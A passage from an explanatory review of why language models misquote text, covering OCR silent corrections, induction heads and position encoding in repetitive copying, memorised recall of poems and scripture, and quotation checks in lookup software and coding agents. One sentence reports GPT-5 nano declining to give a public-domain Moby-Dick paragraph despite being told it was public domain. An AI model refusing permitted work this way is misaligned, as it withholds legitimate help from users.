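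The VLMs followed that instruction inconsistently. Qwen 3.6, running with reasoning, corrected the misspelling "avejas" but kept "permamentes", a slip for "permanentes" ("permanent"). This is arguably worse than correcting everything, because a reader who sees some misspellings in a transcript will assume that all the typist's errors are still there. A correction can also involve a guess about meaning. "Avejas" is one letter away from both "abejas" ("bees") and "ovejas" ("sheep"), and only the context can show which the typist meant.

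The traditional program docTR didn't seem to correct spelling, but it misread more of the text, with a character error rate of 5.7% on a typical page, against 1.7% for Qwen 3.6. Gardella and colleagues warn that the lower rate can hide worse errors. VLMs replaced people's names and countries with other plausible ones, usually where the page was clearly legible, and added names to lists. These errors are serious in an archive that people use to investigate human-rights abuses.

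In *Reading or Guessing?* (2026), Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues compared five VLMs with two traditional systems on printed editions in Ancient Greek and Arabic. They altered the characters in some texts and printed them as clear images, much as in FaithC4. At the strongest alteration, the character error rate in Greek rose by 13 to 42 percentage points for the VLMs and by 3 to 6 points for the traditional systems. The Arabic results were similar. Reordering the words without altering them had much less effect.

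The researchers point out that the VLMs may have struggled with unfamiliar sequences of characters instead of correcting them. To separate the two explanations in Greek, they measured how much each token's probability depended on the image. If a model would be almost as likely to write a word without seeing the page, the word probably comes from its prior. When olmOCR-2-7B replaced one Greek word with another, its output depended less on the image than when it confused similar letters. Qwen3-VL-8B's word replacements depended more on the image, so two models can make the same kind of fluent mistake for different reasons.

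Attempts to strengthen the page's influence also had mixed results. One method, M3ID, favours tokens whose probability depends on the image. It lowered the character error rates of two Qwen models by 1.1 and 1.7 points in Greek but raised them by 7.8 and 2.9 points in Arabic.

The prior doesn't always favour modern spelling, either. *CHURRO* (2025) reports that most VLMs tried to turn historical characters into modern English ones, and describes a prompt change meant to prevent this. But in *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* (2025), models transcribing 18th-century Russian books inserted letters that Peter the Great's reforms had already abolished. GPT-4o did so in 59% of the files. The most likely explanation is that the models had learned what old Russian usually looks like and made these books look older than they were.

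### From images to digital text

Models that read images have to work out the letters first, and they may get them wrong before the language prior plays any part. This mistake is impossible with digital text, because when a user pastes in a sentence containing "prios", the model receives the exact tokens of the misprint. The source should then influence the output more strongly than it does with images, so the rates in FaithC4 and the archive studies probably overstate how often models correct pasted text.

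This extra source of error can be large when the text is random. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026), vision-language models that read normal text with 97 to 98% precision lost 40 to 60% on random text, while a traditional system lost only 4.9%. The models had apparently been relying on their knowledge of language to read the page at all. Silent correction can't explain the difference, because random text has no correct version. In the benchmark by Zhang, Gao and colleagues, where random keys were given as digital text rather than images, DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied 99% of them perfectly.

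Chatbots quoting digital text probably err toward the usual word, as VLMs do when they transcribe. A VLM writes its transcription with the same kind of next-token generator that a chatbot uses to quote a document, and Resisting Correction found the same preference in digital text. None of these studies measures how often a 2026 model corrects a misprint in digital text that it was told to quote.

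### When users want corrections

Most people who ask a chatbot to copy an address from a messy email would be glad to have "Lodnon" fixed. Someone searching a newspaper archive for "parliament" also wants to find the pages where a scanner produced "parliarnent". *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (2026) describes a contest in repairing scanned text, where systems are judged mainly on whether they recover the correct words, because that helps search more than reproducing every typographic detail. The organisers object to silently modernising the vocabulary or adding plausible content, which they regard as altering the source.

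The language prior also helps models read. Faint or broken letters on microfilm often can't be identified one by one, and knowing Spanish helps a model work out the word. This is presumably part of why Qwen 3.6 made far fewer errors than docTR on the Uruguayan pages. Without the prior, a model would keep every misprint it could read, but it would read fewer words.

Correcting errors is a fault mainly when the user has asked for the exact text or plans to quote the result. But users who want corrections may also get changes they didn't ask for. According to *How Far Can Prompting Go for Minimal-Edit Ukrainian Grammatical Error Correction?* (2026), models given a general instruction to fix errors also rephrase sentences and swap in synonyms where nothing was wrong. *Leveraging What's Overfixed* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo and two other older OpenAI models overcorrected even when instructed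 to avoid unnecessary changes.

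## Why do models lose their place in long or repetitive text?

A model can lose its place while quoting and copy real words from the wrong point in the source, so that it skips a passage or writes one twice. This differs from silently correcting a misprint, where the model is at the right point but writes the wrong word. Models lose their place mostly in text that repeats itself, because they find it largely by matching the last few tokens they wrote against the source.

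### Induction heads

Models get plenty of practice at copying during training. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) reports that about 60% of the tokens in a large collection of web text also appear in the preceding 4,000 tokens.

Much of the copying in a transformer, the type of network behind most current LLMs, depends on attention heads called induction heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines them by two properties: they find an earlier place where the current token occurred, and they raise the score of the token that came next. Suppose a text contains "Pale Fire", and the model has just written "Pale" again. The basic version then works in two steps:

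1. In an early layer, a "previous-token head" has already added information to each token about the one before it, so "Fire" carries the information that "Pale" came first.
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, "Pale", with this stored information. It finds a match at "Fire" and raises the score of "Fire" as the next token.

Some attention heads in GPT-2 work differently, picking up the position of the earlier "Pale" and moving one token forward from there. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, the process is more complex in larger models but still relies on matching a repeated sequence and retrieving what followed it.

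Copying depends heavily on induction heads. In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) disabled these heads in language models, and the models could no longer copy short strings reliably. Disabling the heads that retrieve the *preceding* token made almost no difference.

### When several places match

A model can match more than one token at a time, but the match may still be too short. Suppose a user asks for a copy of 0110101100, and each digit is one token. The sequence 0110 occurs twice:

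0110 **1** 0110 **0**

The sequence 0110 occurs twice in the source, followed by 1 the first time and 0 the second. A model that matches only the last four digits can't distinguish the two occurrences when copying. By the time it reaches the last digit, its own output also contains the first 0110 and the 1 after it, so two of the three earlier matches are followed by the wrong digit.

Matching five digits would solve the problem here, because only the second 0110 has a 1 in front of it. Other strings need longer matches. In a run of 500 zeros, every stretch looks the same, so matching can't show whether the model has written 300 zeros or 400.

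Contracts can cause the same problem when their clauses open with the same words, as in this constructed example:

*Within 30 days of written notice, the Supplier shall repair any defective part. The Supplier shall pay for transport. Within 30 days of written notice, the Supplier shall refund any overpayment.*

The first and third sentences share their first nine words. If a model quoting the passage continues the first sentence with "refund any overpayment", it leaves out the duties to repair parts and pay for transport. The resulting sentence appears word for word in the contract, so a program that searches the source for it will report a match. If the model instead continues the third sentence with "repair any defective part", it goes back to the first sentence and may copy the second again.

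Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, worked out how well this kind of matching can do. They proved that a transformer with only two layers can copy a string by finding its last *n* tokens in the source and writing the token that follows. Its error rate is below the probability that the source contains the same sequence of *n* tokens twice. For a random string of *L* tokens drawn from *D* different symbols, that probability satisfies

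probability of a repeat < *L*² ÷ *D*ⁿ

For a string of 1,000 random letters, the formula requires matches of 6 letters to keep the chance of a repeat below 1%. For the same number of random zeros and ones, it requires matches of 27 digits. Neither figure applies to a contract, where phrases recur far more often than they would by chance.

The researchers also trained small transformers to copy random letters, then tested them on strings with an inserted duplicate sequence. Duplicates of up to four letters hardly affected accuracy, but longer ones lowered it. The models had apparently learned to match about five letters.

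### Copying tests on leading models

Wen, Zhang and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested five leading models on two tasks in June 2026 for *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026). The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus.

In **binary copy**, the model reproduces a string that uses only two symbols and is 128 to 4,095 symbols long. Some strings repeat at every scale. To make one, a program starts with a random digit and repeatedly joins two copies of the string with another random digit between them, so 0 might become 010 and then 0100010. The other strings are random letters, 95% of them "a" and 5% "b". The researchers chose symbols that are single tokens for each model, so the way the models split text can't explain the errors.

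In **list conversion**, the model rewrites 200 to 500 measurements as a Python list. The measurements come from simulated signals, such as a pendulum's swing, that repeat every 2 to 10 values. The score depends only on the numbers, not the formatting.

All five models failed on a substantial share of the inputs, even though the inputs were far shorter than the models' context limits. Accuracy fell as the inputs got longer, often to well below 50%.

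The two tasks probably cause different mistakes. In list conversion the signals repeat exactly, so matching the last few values nearly always gives the correct next one. The hard part is stopping after the right number of values, and most of the wrong answers were presumably lists that were too long or too short. The other task uses strings of mostly "a", with an average of about 19 between one "b" and the next. The model has to reproduce the length of each run, but a run of 17 looks much like one of 18.

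A further experiment varied the amount of repetition while keeping the length at 1,000 letters. The researchers took a random block of 4 to 10 letters, all "a" or "b", and repeated it to fill the string. They then switched each letter to the other one with a probability between 2% and 30%. With a four-letter block, switching 2% of letters leaves about 92% of the blocks intact, while switching 25% leaves 32%. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus all copied the strings less accurately as the share of intact blocks rose, although a person would find the more regular strings easier to remember.

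Wen and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous matches. Silent correction could also contribute, since one switched letter in a regular pattern resembles a misprint, and the model may write the letter the pattern predicts. The scores can't separate the two explanations because an answer counted as correct only if all 1,000 letters were right.

At least three of the models also did little or no reasoning. The researchers turned reasoning off for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus and set it to low for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They state no setting for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. A model allowed to reason more might number the symbols or copy them in short blocks, and a model that can run code could avoid the problem altogether.

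### Why models don't just count positions

A model could avoid ambiguous matches by using position. To write the 400th symbol, it would copy the 400th symbol of the source, regardless of the symbols around it. Most models represent position in a way that makes this hard to learn.

Most leading models use rotary position embedding (RoPE). It rotates the numbers that represent a token by an angle that depends on the token's position. When an attention head compares two tokens, the result depends on the difference between their angles, and therefore on how far apart they are. This makes it easy to learn a rule such as "fetch the token 12 places back". But the distance in a copying task depends on the length of the source:

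distance to the next source token = length of the source + length of the text between source and copy − 1

If three tokens separate the source from the copy, the distance is 12 for a 10-token source and 502 for a 500-token source. The distance stays the same throughout one copy but varies between sources, so the model has to compute it each time.

Wen and colleagues proved that a transformer with one layer and a relative encoding like RoPE can't copy every binary string of up to five digits. With two layers it can, at least up to a length that depends on the size of the numbers in the network. Large models have dozens of layers, so they should be able to copy by position. The researchers conclude that training leads them to use a different method.

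To see what that might be, they trained a two-layer model on binary strings and examined its attention. Some of it went to the markers around the source string, which a model could use to work out positions, and some followed the pattern typical of induction heads. In the last layer, the model attended to the correct digit and also, at regular intervals, to wrong ones nearby. The researchers therefore think that large models mix the two methods too, but this is still a conjecture because they didn't look inside any of the five leading models.

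The training text probably affects how models keep their place. In *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (2024), small models trained on data with few repeated sequences relied on matching rather than position once at least three tokens matched. They also did poorly on data that was much more or less repetitive than their training data. Most writing seldom repeats long sequences exactly, so training on it does little to teach a model to count.

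Extra training on copying doesn't necessarily fix this. Veitsman and colleagues trained GPT-2 on strings of up to 100 characters and tested it on strings of 101 to 200. It copied the longer strings perfectly when no character repeated, but its accuracy dropped when some did. Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to copy two-symbol strings, and it still failed.

### Giving text rows and columns

A proposed solution, 2D-RoPE, gives each token a row number and a column number instead of a single position. A line break starts a new row and resets the column to zero. If the source is on one line and the copy is on the next, each source token is in the same column as its copy, or a fixed number of columns away, however long the string is. The model can then learn one rule that works for every length.

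The researchers trained language models with 350 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using either RoPE or 2D-RoPE. They then trained each model to copy strings of up to about 1,000 symbols. Each string contained two different symbols, in proportions ranging from an even mix to 95% of one symbol. The table shows the percentage of perfect copies at that length and at longer lengths.

| Model | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
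|---|---|---|---|---|
| 730 million parameters, RoPE | 99.6 | 29.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 730 million parameters, 2D-RoPE | 100 | 96.3 | 72.8 | 15.8 |
| 1.4 billion parameters, RoPE | 99.6 | 26.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.4 billion parameters, 2D-RoPE | 100 | 100 | 92.0 | 61.8 |

The 730-million-parameter models in the table had the longer of two training runs. The RoPE models had learned to copy at the lengths they trained on but failed completely at four times that length. The larger 2D-RoPE model did about as well as its RoPE counterpart on general tests of common sense and knowledge, averaging 46.8% against 45.9%, so its better copying doesn't seem to have made it worse at other tasks.

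It's less clear whether 2D-RoPE would help with real quotations. Most of the advantage disappeared when an asterisk replaced the line break between source and copy. Auto-2D-RoPE, a variant that learns where rows should begin, restored it in a small model. But a quotation can start in the middle of a line, so the shift between columns varies. If the passage covers several lines, the number of rows between source and copy varies too. The method makes the search much simpler when the layout is as regular as in a copying exercise, but most documents aren't laid out that way.

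### How much misquotation does this explain?

Models probably lose their place little in ordinary prose. The Tsinghua strings were deliberately repetitive, and models do far better on text that isn't. Veitsman and colleagues had two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, copy 500 passages of about 500 tokens from recent scientific papers, including some with equations, and neither made a mistake. The researchers used these passages to choose prompts that worked, so the result is a best case, but it shows that small models can copy several hundred words of prose perfectly.

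The newer Qwen3-8B scored only 77% on scientific papers in the exact-copying benchmark, but it also had to find the passage and stop at the right place, and some reference answers were faulty. For prose, these problems seem to matter more than the model losing its place partway through a passage.

To see what repetition does, the same researchers tested models on "Lorem ipsum", the imitation Latin that designers use as filler. They shuffled words and repeated some sentences so that neither meaning nor grammar would help a model keep its place. This time the models made mistakes. In one case the source sentence ended "dolorem tempora magnam." The model wrote "magnam" and then "velit neque", because "velit" had followed "magnam" earlier in the paragraph. It then repeated the sentence it had just copied.

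The errors almost always began at a token that had more than one possible successor in the paragraph. The researchers treat this as strong evidence for ambiguous matching, partly because each paragraph contained about 32 different tokens like this and 40 with only one successor. But a token must occur at least twice to have two successors, while many of the others may have occurred only once. In a 500-token paragraph, the ambiguous tokens probably filled most positions, so many errors would have started at one by chance. This makes the count less convincing than the "magnam" example.

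The meaning of a text normally helps a model choose between matching places in it. Older open models copied web passages less accurately when Jelassi and colleagues shuffled the words first. So the language prior that causes silent corrections also helps a model keep its place.

Long text can be harder to copy even without repetition within the text, at least for small models. Godey and Artzi gave models with 1.7 billion parameters a sequence of random tokens twice in a row and measured how well they predicted the second copy. Standard models got worse as the sequence grew. At 1,024 tokens, one of them did worse on average than it would have by giving every token in its vocabulary the same probability. Random sequences contain few repeats, so ambiguous matches can't be the main cause.

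Godey and Artzi blame the network's output layer, which converts a fairly short list of internal numbers into scores for the whole vocabulary. During training, corrections lose more than 99% of their signal as they pass back through this layer. When the researchers added a component that selects a position in the context and copies the token there, two of their three designs predicted the second half almost perfectly at every length tested. These models also had far fewer induction heads, 4 instead of 13 to 15 on one test.

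This weakness seems to matter less in large models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied nearly all the long random keys in the exact-copying benchmark. Such keys have few repeated sequences, so matching works well. The same model had trouble with the Tsinghua strings, some of which were much shorter in characters but full of repeats. The tests used different prompts and scoring, but the results suggest that repetition is a bigger problem than length for a model of this size.

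Losing the place also can't explain most small changes in quotations. A model that turns "isn't" into "is not" goes on with the correct next word, so it hasn't lost its place. The model that reworded Nabokov's sentence in the experiment by Feucht and colleagues kept its place too. In an overrun, the model is at the right point in the source but fails to stop.

The risk is greatest in documents with many near-identical lines, such as server logs, price lists, DNA sequences and song lyrics with a refrain. Contracts carry a moderate risk. Their stock phrases can run to dozens of words, but the clauses around them differ and are usually numbered. Some of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 62 failures on contract clauses may have been jumps from one clause to a similar one. There doesn't seem to be a published count of such jumps in real contracts, but a program could produce one by checking where in the source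 each part of a faulty quotation came from.

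## How accurate are quotations given from memory?

A model that quotes from memory has no source text to copy, so its accuracy depends largely on how often the passage appeared in its training data and in how many versions. Accuracy varies widely between texts. In one 2026 test, GPT-5.2 gave an acceptable version of the next line in 92.6% of cases for Shakespeare's sonnets and 2.6% for the medieval Persian poet Saadi.

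### How often the text occurred in training

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of repetition in *Hubble* by training models on web text with added book passages, biographies and other material. They randomly chose how many copies of each added text to include, from none to 256. How well a model remembered a text depended on how often the text appeared relative to the size of the whole training collection. For example, a model is more likely to remember a password that appears once in a small collection than one that appears once in a large collection. Models could also forget a text that stopped appearing partway through training.

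Each extra copy of a text in the training data adds less to the chance that a model memorises it. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) confirms an earlier finding that this chance rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 1,000 copies to 2,000 raises it about as much as going from 10 to 20. Famous texts are much more likely to be memorised because people keep reprinting and quoting them. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* (2024), D'Souza and Mimno found that the most likely reason for ChatGPT to have memorised a poem was its inclusion in the 1983 *Norton Anthology of Literature*.

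Copies help less with exact wording when they differ from one another. Suppose two-thirds of the copies of a passage have a comma at some point and the rest don't, and the model has learned those proportions. It will then write the comma about two-thirds of the time. If there are ten such points and the choices are independent, the chance of matching the majority version at all ten is (2/3)¹⁰, or about 2%. (Real choices aren't fully independent, since one edition's spelling makes the same edition's punctuation more likely.)

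Liu et al. (2025) found that models can sometimes complete a passage word for word even when that exact passage never appeared in training. Similar passages or predictable phrasing may be enough. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats their experiment.

### Exact and near-exact recall

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* measures how much small variations matter. The researchers gave a model 50 tokens of a text and calculated the probability that it would write the next 50 exactly:

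exact probability = P(token 1) × P(token 2) × … × P(token 50)

Each P is the probability of the correct token, given all the tokens before it. The second measure also counts near misses:

near-verbatim probability = the sum of the probabilities of all 50-token continuations within five edits of the original

Edits here are counted in tokens, not characters. The reported values are lower bounds because there are too many possible continuations to add up.

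For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a 14% chance of producing the exact text and at least a 72% chance of coming within five edits of it. A 14% chance of reproducing the whole passage means that the model gave the correct token a probability of about 96% on average. Always choosing the most probable token would have produced one of the near misses instead of the exact text.

The gap was much wider for the *Orlando* passage mentioned earlier, where allowing five edits raised Llama 2 70B's probability of reproducing it from about 0.0007 to 0.41. Differences in punctuation or spacing often cause such gaps. For one *Gatsby* passage, the same model had a near-verbatim probability of 0.777 but an exact-match probability below 0.001, and the difference was a space after the dash in "money—that". The researchers suggest that the models may have trained on several editions or may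 have learned how spelling and punctuation normally vary.

Larger models remember more text, but not always exactly. The number of passages from *The Great Gatsby* that a model had at least a 1-in-1,000 chance of reproducing near-verbatim rose from 240 for Llama 2 7B to 4,324 for Llama 2 70B. Of those 4,324 passages, 1,606 met the threshold only when near misses were counted along with exact matches. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these figures illustrate the measure but are weak evidence about current models.

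Most text is also far less familiar than *Gatsby*. OLMo 2 32B reached the same low threshold on only 2.57% of passages from Wikipedia articles in its own training data, even when near misses were counted.

### Poems, novels and scripture

Researchers can score recall of canonical texts against an agreed wording. In *GhazalBench*, Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) tested seven models on the ghazals of Hafez and Saadi, short Persian poems in couplets that many Iranians quote in conversation. Each model received the poet's name and the first line of a couplet, and had to supply the second line without searching the web. They ran a similar test on pairs of lines from Shakespeare's sonnets. The table shows the percentage of acceptable answers, with dashes where they didn't test a model.

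| Model | Shakespeare | Hafez | Saadi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.3 | 3.6 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.6 | 44.5 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 91.7 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.3 | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 19.7 | 0.7 | – |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.0 | 0.2 | – |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.6 | 0.2 | – |

These scores are too generous to count as rates of exact quotation. An answer passes if its character error rate is at most 0.2, so "We do expect the U.S. to act before Jan. 5." would pass as a quotation of the earlier example sentence, although it reverses the meaning. But a model could fail despite perfectly remembering a line from another edition that words it differently.

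The difference between Hafez and Saadi is more informative than the difference between English and Persian, because both poets wrote ghazals in Persian. Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh think the models' training data may have included much less of Saadi's work than of Hafez's, though they couldn't check.

GPT-5.2 seemed to retain something of Saadi's lines. It chose the correct second line from three options 85.5% of the time. Meaning and style may have helped it choose, so this doesn't prove that it had memorised the lines.

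Hints didn't always help. GPT-5.2's score fell from 44.5% to 23.1% when the prompt included all the words of the missing Hafez line in scrambled order. Perhaps the model was rearranging the words instead of recalling the line.

A small test on prose shows how a quotation given from memory can go wrong partway through. In *Reconstructing Moby-Dick with large language models*, the blogger osyuksel gave four OpenAI models three paragraphs of the novel and asked for the next one, 59 times per model. GPT-4o came close to the original in 49% of cases, while GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano never did.

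In one failure, GPT-4o reproduced the first 48 words exactly. It then dropped a comma, wrote four more correct words, and described two ships' officers "amicably exchanging hails with the mates of the Pequod", which isn't in the original paragraph. A model quoting from context can use the source to recover after a slip, but here GPT-4o had only its own words to work from, and it invented a plausible scene.

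In *IslamicEval 2025* (Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues, 2025), six models answered 251 questions in Arabic and quoted evidence from the Qur'an and from hadiths, reports of the Prophet Muhammad's words and deeds. Experts in Islamic studies then checked the quotations. ALLaM-7B, a model built for Arabic, got 84% of its Qur'an verses right, while the slightly larger Llama 3.1 8B got 5% right. Training on the right texts evidently matters more than a small difference in size.

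Hadiths were harder for nearly every model, and ALLaM-7B got only 59% of them right. Mubarak and colleagues point out that the Qur'an is fairly short and has a standard text, while the hadith collections are much larger and more variable. For about two-thirds of the wrong quotations in the test data, the experts found no genuine passage to use as a correction, so many of the errors weren't slips in a real quotation.

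Even the best commercial models make many errors when quoting from memory. In *Mitigating LLM hallucinations in Quranic content*, Alghifari, Kartiwi and colleagues (2026) report that the best commercial models reproduced up to 69% of Qur'an verses exactly, while most small open models reproduced under 1%.

The most widely reported figures for the Bible come from Gruenewald, who heads the Bible app YouVersion. He said that the best model misquotes popular translations at least 15% of the time, and some models up to 60%. The Australian Prayer Network's *AI's Bible Misquotes Range From 15% to 60%* (2026) adds that some of these errors may involve only commas or small changes in wording. Without a published method, it's impossible to tell how many of the errors change the meaning.

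### When a famous wording takes over

A strong memory can also make a model give the famous version of a phrase when the user wants a different one. Memo Trap, one of the winning tasks in a contest run by McKenzie and colleagues, tests for this with 936 examples. One prompt contains an instruction to write a quote that ends in "heavy", along with the opening words "Absence makes the heart grow". The test checks whether the model gives a higher probability to "heavy" or to "fonder", the proverb's usual ending.

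In most model families, accuracy fell steadily as the models grew, presumably because larger models have memorized the proverb better. GPT-4 did worse than chance and worse than every GPT-3 model. But the test may be slightly unfair, because a model could write "fonder" and still end a longer sentence with "heavy".

Gema and colleagues repeated the test with reasoning models in 2025. More reasoning made o3 and o4-mini more accurate but Claude Sonnet 4 less accurate. Reasoning had helped all three models in the Resisting Correction task, where they had to keep an odd word in the prompt. Reasoning therefore seems to help less reliably when a model has to depart from a phrase it has memorized.

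The same tendency could lead models to repeat popular misquotations. In the film *Casablanca*, Ilsa says "Play it, Sam", but many people know the line as "Play it again, Sam". If the popular version was more common in the training data, a model might give it as the line from the film. Articles that correct the mistake would make this less likely. None of these studies tests such cases.

### Training that discourages verbatim recall

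After a model has learned from web text, developers usually train it further to answer requests instead of just continuing the text. This may worsen recall. Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh tested two small models on Shakespeare before and after such training. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 8.3% to 2.0%, and Gemma 2 9B's from 20.6% to 4.6%. They call the result preliminary because the two versions of each model also received different prompts.

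Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, found a more selective effect in Llama 3.1 8B. After further training, the model continued 1.2% of book excerpts from memory, down from 16.0%. But when users asked for the opening of a named poem or public-domain book, it succeeded 26.5% of the time before the training and 28.0% after. An answer counted as a success if more than half of its first 50 words matched the source in order. The model apparently retained the texts but had become less likely to reproduce them without being asked.

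A model that reproduces long passages of a copyrighted work may expose its developers to legal claims, so they have a reason to prevent it. Chen and colleagues tested a method that teaches models to paraphrase instead. They collected 16,000 web passages that a model could largely reproduce from memory, had another model paraphrase them, and trained the first model to prefer the paraphrases.

After training to avoid repeating passages verbatim, Llama 3.1 8B continued only 1.6% of book excerpts from memory, but its success at quoting famous texts on request also fell, from 26.5% to 1.5%. The training passages came from a general web collection, so the model learned to avoid verbatim text in general. This would be a drawback for anyone who wants it to quote the opening of an out-of-copyright novel.

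Another version of the training solved much of the problem by labeling each example "Copying: Yes" or "Copying: No" and teaching the model to prefer the original wording when the label allowed it. With copying allowed, the chat model Tulu 3 8B quoted famous texts successfully 27.5% of the time, almost the same as the 28.0% before this training. With copying forbidden, the rate was 10.5%.

The Swiss developers of the open Apertus models try to prevent memorisation during training. Their method consistently skips some of the tokens in a passage when it adjusts the network, so the model doesn't learn to predict them from the surrounding text. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the models recalled book passages that occurred up to 128 times in the training data no better than passages that were not in it. The test passages came from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly out-of-copyright books, so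 the method blocks recall of texts that anyone may legally quote as well as copyrighted ones.

It can be hard to tell whether a commercial chatbot is unable to quote a text or has been restricted from quoting it. In the *Moby-Dick* test, GPT-5 nano once declined to give the paragraph and offered a summary, although the prompt said the book was in the public domain. osyuksel couldn't determine whether the GPT-5 models failed because they were small or because OpenAI had trained them not to quote.

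### Quote-Tuning

Training can also make a model quote more. Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, developed a method called Quote-Tuning, which rewards answers that reuse the wording of a trusted collection, in this case Wikipedia. The idea is that readers can check a statement more easily if its words come directly from a reliable source. The reward is

QUIP score = 25-character strings in the answer that also occur in Wikipedia ÷ all 25-character strings in the answer

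The strings overlap, each starting one character after the last. The model writes several answers to each question, and a program ranks them by QUIP score, so no human has to judge them. The program then selects two answers of similar length, one with a clearly higher score. Further training raises the probability of the higher-scoring answer relative to the other.

The largest reported increase in quoting is 130%. On questions that people had typed into Google, Llama 2 7B's average quoting score rose from 34.9% to 54.5%, a relative increase of 56%. Its answers also became slightly closer to the reference answers and more fluent. On questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, the score rose from 26.8% to 41.4%, but the answers matched the references slightly less well.

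In one example, the question was who had won the NBA's Most Valuable Player award the most times. The original model answered LeBron James, but then credited Bill Russell with more awards than James. After Quote-Tuning, the model correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, who won six, and the QUIP score rose from 3.9% to 60.6%.

However, a high score doesn't guarantee an accurate quotation. Twenty-five characters is about four or five words, so a model could join genuine fragments from different articles into a false sentence and still score well. The basketball answer also has no quotation marks and names no article, so a reader can't tell which words come from Wikipedia without running the checking program.

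## What happens when altered quotations reach software, print and the courts?

A program that searches for the exact text will reject a genuine quotation over one missing comma, while people tend to trust even an invented sentence if it has quotation marks around it. In 2025 and 2026, invented or reworded quotations appeared in a book about truth, on a technology news site and in a motion before a federal court.

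### A missing comma in a lookup

Suppose an advice service has a model answer tenants' questions about their leases, and one lease contains this sentence (a constructed example):

*If the tenant gives notice, the landlord shall return the deposit within 30 days.*

The software works in four steps:

1. The model answers the question and adds a quotation from the lease as evidence.
2. A program searches the lease for exactly that string of characters.
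3. If the program finds the string, it turns the quotation into a link to that line of the lease.
4. If it finds nothing, it deletes the quotation, along with any claim that now has no evidence.

Suppose the model leaves out the comma after "notice". The answer is still right, and the missing comma wouldn't matter to a tenant, but the search fails. The program can't distinguish this quotation from an invented clause, so it deletes both the quotation and the 30-day deadline. A more lenient program would keep the answer and drop only the link, leaving the tenant to search the lease for the clause. If the programmer forgets to check for a failed search, the program could link the quotation to the end of the lease. This can happen in the programming language Python, where a failed search returns −1, which Python also reads as the position of a text's last character.

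Such losses can add up. In the clinical guideline study, a strict lookup would have thrown away nearly a quarter of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations over differences such as capitals and dashes. (The study's looser check wouldn't rescue the tenant's quotation, because it doesn't ignore commas.)

Accepting quotations that are nearly right would solve this problem, but it would also let serious errors through. If the model keeps the comma but writes "90 days" instead of "30 days", it still changes only one character in 81, so both versions have an edit distance similarity of about 0.99. Any threshold on that measure that accepts the missing comma also accepts the wrong deadline. The software would then link the false quotation to the real clause, and many tenants would take the link as proof that the quotation is accurate. Ignoring all punctuation would allow the missing comma and still catch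 the wrong deadline, but it would also treat "15%" and "1.5%" as identical.

### Code editors that search for the old text

Coding agents, models that work through a programming task in many steps, face this problem constantly because many edit by search and replace. The model writes the old text and the new text, and a tool looks for the old text in the file. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) prints the rules of one such tool. The match must be "byte-exact", including spaces and line endings. The tool also rejects an edit if the old text occurs more than once, unless the model supplies more of the surrounding lines or asks to replace every occurrence. *AT-AT* (2026), a paper about rewriting tools' instructions automatically, describes a version of the coding agent OpenCode that had much the same rules.

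The two rules are hard to satisfy together. A short piece of old text may occur twice in the file. A longer piece is more likely to be unique, but the model has to copy more tokens correctly, including indentation, so an error is more likely.

*CODESTRUCT* (2026) also gives repeated text and mismatched spaces or formatting as the typical causes of failed replacements. In *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025), failed searches for the old text were more common in runs where the agent didn't solve its task, but they may not be why it failed. Harder tasks probably take more edits, which gives more chances for a search to fail, and the stronger models in that study wasted more steps even though they solved more tasks. A failed search is also fairly easy to recover from, because the tool returns an error and leaves the file unchanged, so the model can reread the lines and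 retry.

Other tools accept looser matches. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) tries nine matching methods in order, from strictest to loosest. The first is an exact search, and the second ignores spaces at the ends of lines. The third looks for a block with the right first and last lines. If several blocks qualify, the lines in between need a similarity of only 0.3. Two functions with the same first and last lines could pass that test even if most of their contents differ, and the edit might then overwrite the wrong one without producing an error message.

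Neither kind of matching catches errors in the new text. A model often writes out several lines to change one, and if it miscopies a line that should have stayed the same, the error goes into the file because the search has already succeeded.

### DELEGATE-52

A model that rewrites a whole document has to reproduce everything it wasn't asked to change. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how much gets damaged when models do this. They tested 19 models on their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, which has 310 sets of documents and editing tasks from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

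Every edit in the benchmark is reversible. In one, the model has to split the accounts of a nonprofit called Hack Club into separate files by type of expense. In a fresh session, it then has to merge those files back into one, in date order. A perfect model would return the original accounts. A program written for that type of document compares the result with the original and scores it, where 100 means that nothing was lost. Each round trip takes two interactions, and the main experiment chains ten round trips.

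The last column of the table is a prediction that assumes every round trip does the same proportional damage as the first.

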